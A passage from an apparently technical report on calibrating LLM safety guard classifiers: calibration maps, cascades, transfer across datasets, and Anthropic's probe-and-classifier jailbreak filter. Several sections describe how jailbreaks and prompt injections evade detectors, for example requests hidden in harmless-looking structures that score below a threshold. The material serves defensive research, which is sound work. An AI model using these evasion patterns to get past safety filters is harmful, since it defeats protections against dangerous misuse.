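| Isotonic | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Platt | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Within each block, the isotonic probability equals the observed share of harmful queries, so the ECE on these eight queries is zero. This doesn't show that the fit is good, because any isotonic fit has an ECE of zero on its own calibration data. The developer needs separate labelled data to measure the error.

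The blocks form plateaus, on which different scores get the same probability. Sood distinguishes plateaus where a higher score really doesn't mean more risk from those that only reflect a lack of data. To tell them apart, he suggests refitting the map on random resamples of the calibration data. A plateau that appears in the same place across the refits is more likely to be real. With eight labels, hardly any plateau would do so.

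Plateaus also affect the ranking, sometimes misleadingly. The raw scores in the example have an AUROC of 0.75, because the harmful query scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs. Isotonic regression raises the AUROC to 0.84, because pooling turns three wrongly ordered pairs into ties and each tie counts as half a pair. On new queries, the same ties may erase correct distinctions. Plateaus also limit the choice of threshold. If 4% of harmless queries fall on one plateau, an operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1% can't flag any query on that plateau.

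### Choosing a map

| | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers to fit | 1 | 2 | One per block |
| Assumed shape | Logits too large or small by a constant factor | Logit of harm changes linearly with the score | Probability never falls as the score rises |
| Ties | None | None | All scores on a plateau |
| Beyond the calibration scores | Continues the curve | Continues the curve | Usually repeats the last value |
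| Ranking | Unchanged | Unchanged if a is positive | No reversals, but ties |

Unfamiliar queries may have scores beyond any in the calibration set, where the maps give quite different probabilities. In the example, a new query with a score of 12 gets a probability of 0.88 from Platt scaling and 1 from isotonic regression, which relies on the single harmful query at score 8. The calibration set has no queries with scores as high as 12 to support either probability.

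The usual advice on sample size comes from *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005), which trained ten kinds of classifier on eight problems, with 4,000 cases for training and another 1,000 for calibration. Isotonic regression could correct any distortion that preserved the order of the scores, but with little data it overfitted and did worse than Platt scaling. *Probability calibration*, in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, cites the paper for the rule that isotonic regression matches or beats Platt scaling with more than about 1,000 samples.

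That rule counts all samples, but the rarer class usually limits the precision. In one of the eight problems only 3% of the cases were positive, so 1,000 calibration cases contained about 30 positives. A guard operator with the same share of harmful queries would have to fit the whole upper part of the curve to about 30 of them.

More recent comparisons mostly find small differences between Platt scaling and isotonic regression, even with little data. In *Fine-grained Approaches*, replacing one with the other changed the ECE by 0.01 to 0.03. On mathematical questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found large improvements with only 50 examples, and isotonic regression often did better. *Pinocchio* (2026) used about 100 labels to calibrate a detector of wrong answers on subjects absent from its training. Platt scaling lowered the ECE from 0.271 to 0.050, and isotonic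 regression lowered it to 0.080. Neither method could restore the ranking quality that the detector had lost on the new subjects.

The distribution of the scores can matter as much as the number of labels. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) compared the calibration maps on five models that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. Isotonic regression was best on four of them. Temperature scaling failed on tree-based models whose probabilities clustered at two values, and Platt scaling slightly worsened a model that was already well calibrated.

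Isotonic regression can map different scores to the same probability, which is a stronger argument against it than its ECE. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* found that, across 22 combinations of model and task, isotonic regression reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3, and sometimes to one. Platt scaling is therefore the safer choice for a guard with a few hundred labels. Isotonic regression makes sense if there are several thousand labels, including at least a few hundred harmful ones, and a reliability diagram still shows a bend after Platt scaling.

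### An isotonic map in a cascade

In *UCCI*, Kotte (2026) tested isotonic regression with far more data than most guard operators have. His cascade uses a small (4B) model and a large (12B) model to extract details such as the camera and lens from photo searches. For each token (a small piece of generated text), he takes the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely candidates. The uncertainty score is one minus the average gap. An isotonic map, fitted on 22,500 labelled queries, converts this score into the probability that the small model's answer contains an error. A query goes to the large model if that probability exceeds a threshold, which Kotte chose using another 15,000 queries.

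The isotonic map lowered the ECE from 0.12 to 0.03, compared with 0.08 for temperature scaling. According to the reliability diagram's caption, these values come from the calibration set, but an isotonic map's ECE would be zero on the data used to fit it. The 0.03 may come from other data, or the description may be inaccurate.

Kotte also derives an error rate. Under standard regularity conditions, the expected ECE of an isotonic map shrinks at least in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of calibration examples. Halving this bound takes eight times as many labels. A second result states that a threshold on the calibrated probability gives the lowest cost for a required accuracy, among policies that use only this uncertainty score. It rests on three assumptions:

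- The large model costs more than the small one.
- The large model is equally accurate whichever queries it receives.
- The probabilities are correctly calibrated.

The second assumption is the most doubtful, because queries that are hard for a small model may also be hard for a large one. It roughly held here, where the large model's F1 score was 0.928 on the queries it received and 0.932 on the full test set. It could easily fail for a guard cascade, for example on a new cipher that neither model can read.

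Kotte reports an F1 score of 0.91 at a cost 31% below that of the large model alone. His cost formula omits the small model's cost for queries sent to the large model, although the small model has to run first to produce the uncertainty score. The large model costs 3.02 times as much as the small one, and the reported average cost of 2.08 implies that about 53% of queries went to the large model. Adding the small model's cost for those queries raises the average to 2.61 and reduces the saving to about 13%. Running both models can therefore remove much of the saving when the large model is only three times as expensive.

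### What calibration adds to a cascade

Kotte concludes that calibration is the part of a cascade most worth engineering, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. An isotonic map never reverses the order of the scores, so a threshold on the raw score can send almost the same queries to the large model as a threshold on the calibrated score, differing only where there are ties. One of his comparison methods used the raw score, and its cost at the same F1 was 2.18, versus 2.08 for the calibrated score. That small gap must come from ties, rounding or the exact placement of the thresholds.

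*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) likewise finds that ranking quality, more than miscalibration, limits how many queries a router can leave to the less expensive model. *AutoRelAnnotator* (2026) describes a cascade that judges whether search advertisements are relevant. Fitting one isotonic map for all classes raised the cascade's accuracy only from 88.2% to 88.5%. Fitting a separate map for each class raised it to 89.1%, because separate maps can change how cases from different classes rank against each other. The separate maps had a higher overall ECE than simple binning (0.017 against 0.010), so the method with the lowest ECE was not the best for routing.

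Calibration matters more when a cascade forwards the queries whose probability of harm is closest to 50%. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can change which score corresponds to 50%, and therefore which queries count as uncertain. Temperature scaling doesn't change that score, so the most uncertain fifth of queries stays the same. It only changes how many queries fall within a fixed band, such as 30% to 70%.

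Better calibrated scores can also make a threshold easier to reuse. *UniGuard* (2026) set a confidence threshold on development data so that its guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters, would decide at least 80% of cases itself. On three other benchmarks, the guard still decided about three quarters of cases when trained with a calibration penalty, but only about two fifths when trained without it. Without the penalty, an operator would have had to send far more cases to human review than planned.

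The larger model may not help even when uncertainty is well calibrated. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* that uncertainty is a poor guide to deferral when the larger model would repeat the error. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues instead train a router to identify the inputs that need the large guard.

A calibration map also can't show which cases are uncertain if the scores don't distinguish them. If a reasoning guard's scores are nearly all 0 or 1, a map might change them to 3% and 91% and bring the ECE close to zero, but the cascade would still have no basis for choosing which queries to pass on.

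The relative harm of each kind of mistake also determines which queries should get a second check. With the 1% threshold from the first section, a large guard is most useful for queries with probabilities near 1%, while a query at 50% is already far above the threshold. A cascade tuned for accuracy would instead focus on queries near 50%, because accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight.

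### When a fitted combination needs no further map

A logistic regression that combines several signals already outputs probabilities. Fitting Platt scaling on the same data would change nothing, provided there is no penalty on large weights and no smoothing of the labels. Platt scaling replaces the regression's logit z with a·z + b, which is another weighted sum of the same signals. Since z is already the best such sum, the best values are a = 1 and b = 0.

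Those probabilities are accurate on new queries only if the developer used held-out signal scores and corrected for the share of attacks in real traffic, as described in the previous section. Any penalty on the weights must also be mild, and the logit of harm must be close to a weighted sum of the signals, a condition that scikit-learn's documentation calls a well-specified model.

A simple check is to fit Platt scaling on fresh labelled queries. If a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, the combination can stay as it is. If a is well below 1, the combination is overconfident, often because it was fitted with too many signals and too few labels. If the reliability diagram is curved, the combination needs an extra term in the regression or, with enough data, an isotonic map. Adding a map without such evidence can do harm. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that logistic regression was well calibrated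 from the start, and that recalibrating it did not help on most of their problems.

### Few harmful examples near a low threshold

An ECE below 2.5% doesn't show that a guard is accurate around a 1% threshold. Suppose a guard assigns a 0.5% probability of harm to 90% of queries, but 3% of those queries are harmful. If it is perfectly calibrated on the rest, its ECE is 0.9 × 2.5%, or 2.25%, which would look like a success by the ICML paper's standard. With a 1% threshold, it would let through every harmful query in that 90%.

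Checking the probabilities in this range takes many labels, because nearly all of the queries there are harmless. If each query has a 1% chance of being harmful, an operator who labels 200 should expect to find two harmful ones, and has a 13% chance of finding none. If none turn up, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%, so the operator can't tell which side of the threshold these queries should be on. To estimate a rate of 1% with a standard error of a fifth of that rate, the operator needs about 25 harmful examples, which means labelling about 2,500 queries from that range of scores.

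Each map handles the shortage differently. Isotonic regression assigns a probability of exactly zero to all scores below the lowest-scoring harmful example, and a query with zero probability passes however much harm a miss would cause. Platt scaling never outputs zero, but its curve at the low end depends mostly on queries with much higher scores, so it is accurate there only if the assumed shape holds at low scores. An operator can improve either map by labelling a random sample of the queries that score near the threshold. This overrepresents that range, so the fit needs to weight each query by the inverse of its chance of selection.

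## Calibrated on one dataset, used on another: nine guard models

An operator fits a calibration map on one set of labelled queries and then uses it on others. In a study that first appeared in October 2024, Liu, Huang and colleagues measured how well this works for nine guard models on 12 datasets. All nine can classify a chatbot's replies, and six can also classify users' prompts. These guards, which include the first three versions of Meta's Llama Guard, are now an older generation, but the reasons for their errors apply to newer ones too.

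### Reading a probability from two tokens

A guard of this kind answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before it picks the word, it computes a raw number for every token in its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues keep only the numbers for the two labels and apply the sigmoid to their difference, as described in the first section. If the number is 2 for "safe" and 5 for "unsafe", the probability of harm is σ(5 − 2), or 95%.

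A single word can change this probability a lot. The first Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 24.5% chance of being unsafe, and a prompt containing only the word "unsafe" an 81.8% chance.

Across seven prompt datasets, the guards' average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. Across four reply datasets, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. A single guard's ECE could also vary widely between datasets. Llama Guard's was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation set and 68.1% on the prompts of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. For replies, the error also depended on which chatbot had written them. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on replies from Qwen and 39.4% on replies from Zephyr, although these groups had only 62 and 33 replies.

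Llama Guard's main problem was that it was too confident when it labelled prompts safe. On WildGuardMix, a set of 1,725 prompts, it missed 61% of the harmful prompts and flagged only 2.4% of the harmless ones. About a third of the prompts it labelled safe were harmful, yet most of its predictions had a confidence above 90%.

The errors were even larger on prompts that carried jailbreak attacks, where the six guards had an average ECE of 51%. WildGuard had the lowest, the 34.9% mentioned in the first section, and an F1 score of 92.8%, which means that at most 13.4% of its labels were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong labels, so at least 21.5 of the 34.9 points must come from underconfidence. WildGuard often recognized the attacks but gave them too low a probability of harm, and a temperature above 1 would make that part of the error worse.

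### One temperature for every dataset

Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each guard on XSTest, then used that temperature on every other dataset. XSTest has 450 prompts, and its harmless questions resemble harmful ones. They also tried contextual and batch calibration, two methods that need no labels. The table gives the average ECE over the seven prompt datasets, in percent.

| Guard | Uncorrected | XSTest temperature | Contextual | Batch |
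|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |

Including XSTest itself in the averages exaggerates even the small improvement from the temperature. Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but its average on the other six datasets fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%. Without XSTest, three of the six guards improved, each by less than a percentage point, and the other three got worse.

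Labels from the dataset being tested helped much more. When Liu and colleagues fitted Llama Guard's temperature on just 100 prompts from the training half of WildGuardMix, its ECE on the test half fell from 28.6% to 19.9%. A temperature fitted on XSTest's 450 prompts had lowered it only to 26.0%.

### Why a calibration map does not transfer

Let π be the share of queries that are harmful. Let f₁(s) be how often harmful queries get the score s, and f₀(s) how often harmless ones do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a query with score s is harmful is

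P(harmful | s) = π f₁(s) / (π f₁(s) + (1 − π) f₀(s))

On the logit scale, this splits into two terms:

logit P(harmful | s) = ln(π / (1 − π)) + ln(f₁(s) / f₀(s))

The first term depends only on how common harmful queries are. The second is the evidence from the score, which depends on what the harmful and harmless queries look like. A calibration map estimates the sum of the two, so it can become wrong if either changes.

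Liu and colleagues' datasets differ both in their share of harmful prompts and in how they define harm. Harmful prompts make up 13% of ToxicChat, which consists of real chatbot traffic, and 44% of XSTest. They make up all of SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, so a guard is calibrated there only if it gives every prompt a probability of harm of 1. OpenAI's moderation set has eight categories of forbidden content and the Aegis set has 13, so the same prompt may count as harmful in one and harmless in the other.

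### Correcting for a changed share of harmful queries

If only the harmful share changes, from π to π′, the operator can replace the first term and leave the second alone:

new logit = old logit − ln(π / (1 − π)) + ln(π′ / (1 − π′))

In terms of odds, this means dividing the guard's odds by the old odds of harm and multiplying by the new ones. Suppose a guard calibrated on balanced data gives a query a 0.9 probability of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. Balanced data has equal numbers of harmful and harmless queries, so this score must be nine times as common among harmful queries as among harmless ones. If 1% of real traffic is harmful, the new odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 9 gives 1 to 11, a probability of 1/12, or about 0.083.

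| Probability on balanced data | Probability when 1% of queries are harmful |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 |

A query that looked 99% certain to be harmful on the benchmark is an even bet in this traffic.

The operator may not need to flag fewer queries after the correction. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, and the query with a corrected probability of 0.083 is well above it. On the balanced scale, this threshold is almost exactly 0.5, so a balanced benchmark's default threshold of 0.5 is about right for an operator who weighs errors this way and has 1% harmful traffic. Applying the 1/101 threshold to uncorrected probabilities would be a mistake, because the guard would then flag queries whose real chance of harm is only 0.01%.

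LLaDA-Guard, the guard in *Safety Reconstructed*, estimates the second term directly. It hides parts of a text and measures the log-probability that a language model assigns to them, first given that the text is unsafe and then given that it is safe. Its score is the first log-probability minus the second. The paper applies the sigmoid to this score, which gives a probability of harm assuming that half of all inputs are harmful. An operator with 1% harmful traffic would subtract 4.6 from the score before applying the sigmoid.

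The operator still has to find out the new share of unsafe inputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classifiers, gives an example in which the share of unsafe social media posts rises from 20% to 35%. Correcting for this adds 0.77 to every logit, so a probability of 50% becomes 68%. The guide also cites evidence that about 50 labelled examples from the new data can recover most of the lost calibration. That is plausible when a third of the posts are unsafe, since 50 labels would include about 17 unsafe ones. If only 1% of queries are harmful, there is a 60% chance that a random sample of 50 contains no harmful queries.

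### Estimating the correction without labels

Contextual and batch calibration, the other two methods in the table, also add a constant to every logit, but they estimate it without labels.

Contextual calibration measures a guard's bias on an input with no content, for which Liu and colleagues used a single space. They divided the guard's probability for each label by its probability for that label on the space, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. This changes nothing for a guard that assigns the space a 50% probability of being unsafe. WildGuard assigns it 0.5%, so the method adds 5.3 to WildGuard's log-odds of "unsafe" on every input, which raises a 1% probability to 67%.

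This made WildGuard almost perfectly calibrated on the two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, with ECEs of 0.1% and 0.2%. On OpenAI's moderation set, where most prompts are harmless, its ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. A blank message is harmless, so a guard that classifies it as safe with high confidence isn't necessarily biased.

Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts because it lowered the average ECE of five of the six guards. But any method that raises all the probabilities of harm will do well on the two datasets that contain only harmful prompts. When those two are excluded, contextual calibration made the average ECE of Llama Guard 2 and 3 slightly worse. For replies, it improved two of the nine guards and worsened the other seven.

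Batch calibration uses real inputs instead of a blank one. It averages the guard's probabilities over a batch of unlabelled queries, divides each label's probability by that label's average, and rescales the results. If the guard's average probability of harm is 70%, the method treats this as a bias towards "unsafe" and lowers every logit by 0.85, even if most of the batch really is harmful. Batch calibration raised WildGuard's ECE on the HarmBench prompts from 6.3% to 30.6%, and it raised the average ECE for all six guards on prompts. On replies, five of the nine guards improved slightly. Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in the share of harmful inputs caused the poor results.

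Batch calibration would do even worse on real traffic. If 1% of queries are harmful and the guard is perfectly calibrated, its average probability of harm is 1%. Batch calibration would then add 4.6 to every logit, which is the reverse of the correction for the harmful share. The guard would give a query with a 1% chance of harm a probability of 50%.

### When the queries themselves are new

The correction for the share of harmful queries adds the same constant to every logit, so it works only if a given score is still equally strong evidence of harm. A new kind of attack can change that. Suppose a score of 0.05 used to be typical of harmless queries, and prompts using a new jailbreak technique now score 0.05 too. The probability of harm at that score has risen, but at 0.9 it may be the same as before, in which case no single constant can correct both.

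In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested this with prompt-injection detectors. He set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a set of harmless user prompts, then kept that threshold on other data. The hardest test used emails and tables with an added instruction that changes the assistant's behavior, such as one to reply in another language. The table gives the results for two trained detectors and a general-purpose language model that he prompted to act as a judge.

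| Detector | AUROC | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.909 | 0.1% | 80.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.625 | 14.5% | 69.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.424 | 39.7% | 69.3% |

The judge still ranked the attacks well above the harmless documents, but nearly all of its scores were below the old threshold. With some labelled documents, an operator could choose a lower threshold or fit a new map and catch many more attacks. This wouldn't work for ProtectAI v2, because its AUROC below 0.5 means the attacks tended to score lower than the harmless documents. Recalibration can't fix that ranking unless it reverses the order of the scores.

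*CorrectGuard* found good ranking but poor calibration in a larger test. It tested its models, which estimate whether a guard's verdict is right, on 13 unseen datasets. AUROC stayed high, but even the best model had an average ECE of 0.206.

If attacks are rare, the overall ECE may look acceptable despite such problems. In another of Biswas's tests, with 60 scam or misinformation attacks mixed with 778 harmless documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an ECE of only 0.062. On the attacks alone, its probabilities differed from the correct answers by an average of 0.907. Biswas proves that m confidently missed attacks among N inputs can add at most m/N to the ECE, so confidently missing all ten attacks in 1,000 queries would add at most 0.01.

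The error on attacks alone isn't a good measure of calibration either. If 1% of queries are harmful, a detector that gives every query a 1% probability of harm is perfectly calibrated overall, but its error on the attacks is 0.99. Such a detector is useless because it can't tell attacks from other queries. Biswas also stresses that the detectors missed attacks with high confidence, giving them an average probability of harm of at most 1%. This is to be expected, because a missed attack has to score below the threshold, and his thresholds for the trained detectors were between 0.004 and 0.028.

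### Newer guards on newly written prompts

Newer guards do better on public benchmarks. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) says Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the best results on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks for classifying prompts and replies. The guard has a strict and a loose mode, and the report's averages use whichever did better on each benchmark, which an operator can't do for new traffic. The guard's probabilities are also less reliable than its verdicts. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an average ECE of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard on held-out benchmarks.

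In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 that he wrote for the study, many of them requests framed as business or research. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. Its accuracy on all 1,445 prompts was 85.3%, a figure sometimes used instead of 91.0% when reporting the drop.

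| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, which Liu and colleagues also tested, lost accuracy. Granite Guardian's accuracy fell least, but it was not much better than chance to begin with.

Part of the fall could come from the different mix of prompts, since all but ten of the new ones were meant to be refused, while over a third of the public ones were harmless. This effect seems small, because Young's figures imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but roughly a third of the harmful new ones.

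Young acknowledges that he may have favoured attacks he expected to succeed in the new prompt set, and with only 145 prompts the margin of error is about eight points. Some labels are also debatable. One example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many services would answer. The guards may have been wrong about such prompts, or their policies may be more permissive than Young's. He suggests that some guards had seen the public prompts in training but says he can't prove it. The study measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the guards' probabilities also fell.

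### How far a threshold had to move

Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, do report probabilities on unfamiliar attacks. Their filter turns a prompt into an embedding and passes it to a small classifier, which they trained on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts. They chose a threshold of 0.25 on validation data and then tested three types of attack:

- Prompts with meaningless text added to the end had an average score of 0.79, and the filter caught all 60.
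- Prompts in encoded text had an average of 0.63, and it caught all 100. This depended on a step that decodes the text first, without which it caught only 7%.
- Prompts that hide the request inside a harmless-looking structure had an average of 0.05, and it caught none of the 60.

To catch the third type, Ahmed and colleagues had to lower the threshold a long way:

| Threshold | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
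|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of these attacks caught | 0% | 0% | 33% | 58% | 75% | 100% |

Going from 0.25 to 0.03 divides the odds by 11. Correcting for the share of harmful queries would not have led an operator to this threshold. The training data was half harmful, so for traffic with 1% harmful queries the correction lowers every probability. A prompt that scored 0.05 would drop to about 0.0005.

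It is unclear how many false alarms the lower threshold would cause, because the paper's figures conflict. The paper reports none at 0.03 among 2,000 harmless prompts, the highest of which scored 0.027. But at the higher threshold of 0.25, it reports a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 95.2%, which implies about 120 false alarms on a test set with the same number of harmless prompts. It also reports that prompts of the third attack type mostly scored between 0.019 and 0.023. Those prompts would pass even at 0.03, and the average for that type couldn't be 0.05 unless a few scored far higher. The paper still has placeholder text in place of the authors' biographies, so it may not have had a careful final check. The complete miss at 0.25 is consistent with the other reported scores, but the exact thresholds are less reliable.

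Ahmed and colleagues also found the 0.03 threshold using the same 60 attacks on which they report catching everything. They suggest keeping 0.25 for most prompts and using 0.03 when a prompt shows signs of this attack, such as a claim that the request is for research. That could work for an attack type the operator already knows. For the next unfamiliar type, the operator would again need labelled examples to learn what scores it gets.

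## Reading the whole conversation with two classifiers: Anthropic's jailbreak filter

A second detector with different blind spots can catch some of the attacks that a filter misses. Anthropic uses this idea to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter with two parts. One is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers Claude computes internally while it processes text. The other is a separate language model fine-tuned as a classifier. The classifiers are called constitutional because a language model generates their training data from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed, such as help with college chemistry homework.

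### Judging a reply together with its prompt

The previous generation of the filter had one classifier for prompts and another for replies, and the second scored each reply without its prompt. The reply "Wait until the house is empty, then go in through the back" is ordinary advice for a pet sitter, but alarming if the user asked about an ex-partner's home. A classifier that reads only the reply has to give both cases the same score.

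An exchange classifier scores the reply together with its prompt. It first scores the prompt alone, then updates the score every few tokens as the reply grows, so the system can stop a reply partway through. Anthropic's existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges, so it needed no special training. But using it this way took 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers, because a larger model now had to read the replies.

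### A probe on all traffic

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues first tried a cascade of two language models. The smaller model screened every exchange and passed about 10% to the larger one. It used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger model, but accounted for about 77% of the total. Further savings therefore had to come from this first stage.

The final version uses a probe there instead. Claude has to compute its activations anyway to write a reply, so the probe only adds a weighted sum for each token:

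z_t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t from all of the model's layers, and training determines the weights w and the constant b. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

The probe has to score each token as it arrives, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two conversations begin with the same harmless questions and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared beginning. Anthropic instead weights each token's loss in proportion to e^z, so tokens with low logits hardly count. The probe can then give the shared beginning a low score with little penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange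 incurs a heavy one. During training, the probe also averages its logits over 16 tokens, so a single odd token can't trigger a flag.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers (people hired to attack the system) whose work was not in the training data. It let through fewer attacks than the small language model and almost as few as the larger one, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

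### Two logits, one score

An exchange passes without further checks if its probe score stays below an escalation threshold. Otherwise the Haiku classifier scores it too, and the system computes

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The system refuses the exchange if the combined score is above a second threshold. (A later section covers what Claude Fable 5 does with flagged queries.) For example, a probe logit of 3 and a classifier logit of −4 give −0.15, so a strongly negative classifier logit can outweigh a positive probe logit. A probe logit of −3 and a classifier logit of 6 would give 1.05, but if −3 is below the escalation threshold, the classifier never runs, so the second stage can't catch attacks that the probe fails to escalate.

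Unlike the fitted logistic regression described earlier, this formula is a weighted average with no constant. Suppose two detectors are independent, each is calibrated on balanced data, and both give a logit of 2, or a probability of 88%. Their combined evidence should give a logit of 4, or 98%, but the average is still 2. This doesn't affect the ranking, but it means the sigmoid of z_final isn't a probability of harm.

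### Why different errors help

On the red-teaming exchanges, the probe and the Haiku classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the Haiku classifier with the small language model helped only modestly. Cunningham and colleagues explain the difference by how similarly the detectors in each pair ranked the attacks. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two language models.

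An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for harmless exchanges and at d for attacks. Averaging two equally good detectors leaves the centres unchanged but reduces the standard deviation to √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between their scores within each group. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

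| | d | ρ | Recall, one detector | Recall, average of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong, similar detectors | 4.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 84% |
| Two weaker, different detectors | 3.6 | 0.3 | 69% | 92% |

Averaging hardly helps the similar pair because their errors coincide. The weaker detectors make different errors, which partly cancel out.

Low correlation alone doesn't make a second detector useful, since a random number would also have a low correlation with any detector. The paper's comparison mixes two effects, because the probe was both more accurate and less similar to the Haiku classifier than the small language model was. But accuracy can't explain the whole improvement, since the probe was slightly weaker than the Haiku classifier and still improved it substantially.

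Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to report the results, which makes the combinations look better than they are. The effect is probably small, because they had only one weight to choose per pair, and equal weights did almost as well when combining the probe with the Haiku classifier.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares an activation probe with a guard model that reads text, at similar false positive rates (3.7% for the probe and 3.0% for the guard). The guard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 64.7% for the probe, but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, compared with 59.5% for the probe. Because these errors are complementary, combining the detectors could cover both kinds of request, although flagging whatever either one flags could raise the false positive rate to as much as 6.7%.

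### Production traffic and red-teaming

Anthropic tested the full system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, so more than 99% of escalated exchanges would have passed.

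The table compares four versions of the filter and gives their computation relative to the previous generation. A high-risk vulnerability is a single attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An answer counts if it scores at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards.

| Version | Computation | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attack queries |
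|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Probe and Haiku classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the newer filter adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original 2025 filter.

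The evidence on refusals is more mixed. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% with the original filter to 0.05% with the final system. Compared with the previous generation in the table, the drop is about a third, and the final system refused more traffic than the two versions before it. These versions protected different Claude models at different times, so some of the differences may come from the traffic. The summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts all refusals, including correct ones.

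The vulnerability counts are too small for a firm ranking. If the final system were no better than the previous generation, red-teamers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding at most one. If it were only as good as the cascade of two language models, that chance would be 48%. Anthropic also changed the rules between rounds, replacing four of the eight questions and offering higher rewards for attacks that worked on many questions.

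Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding an attack that worked on all eight questions. Participants in the bounty programme for the cascade of two language models also found no such attack, but outside experts later found universal jailbreaks for the cascade using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Calibrated to a refusal rate

Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. With 100,000 conversations, for example, the threshold would be just below the 100th highest score. They use "calibrated" in this sense, not to mean that the scores match observed frequencies of harm.

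This method needs no examples of attacks, which are rare and quickly become outdated. It works for scores on any scale, including the weighted average above, and it makes different classifiers comparable because all of them refuse the same share of WildChat. The operator also decides directly how many ordinary conversations to interrupt.

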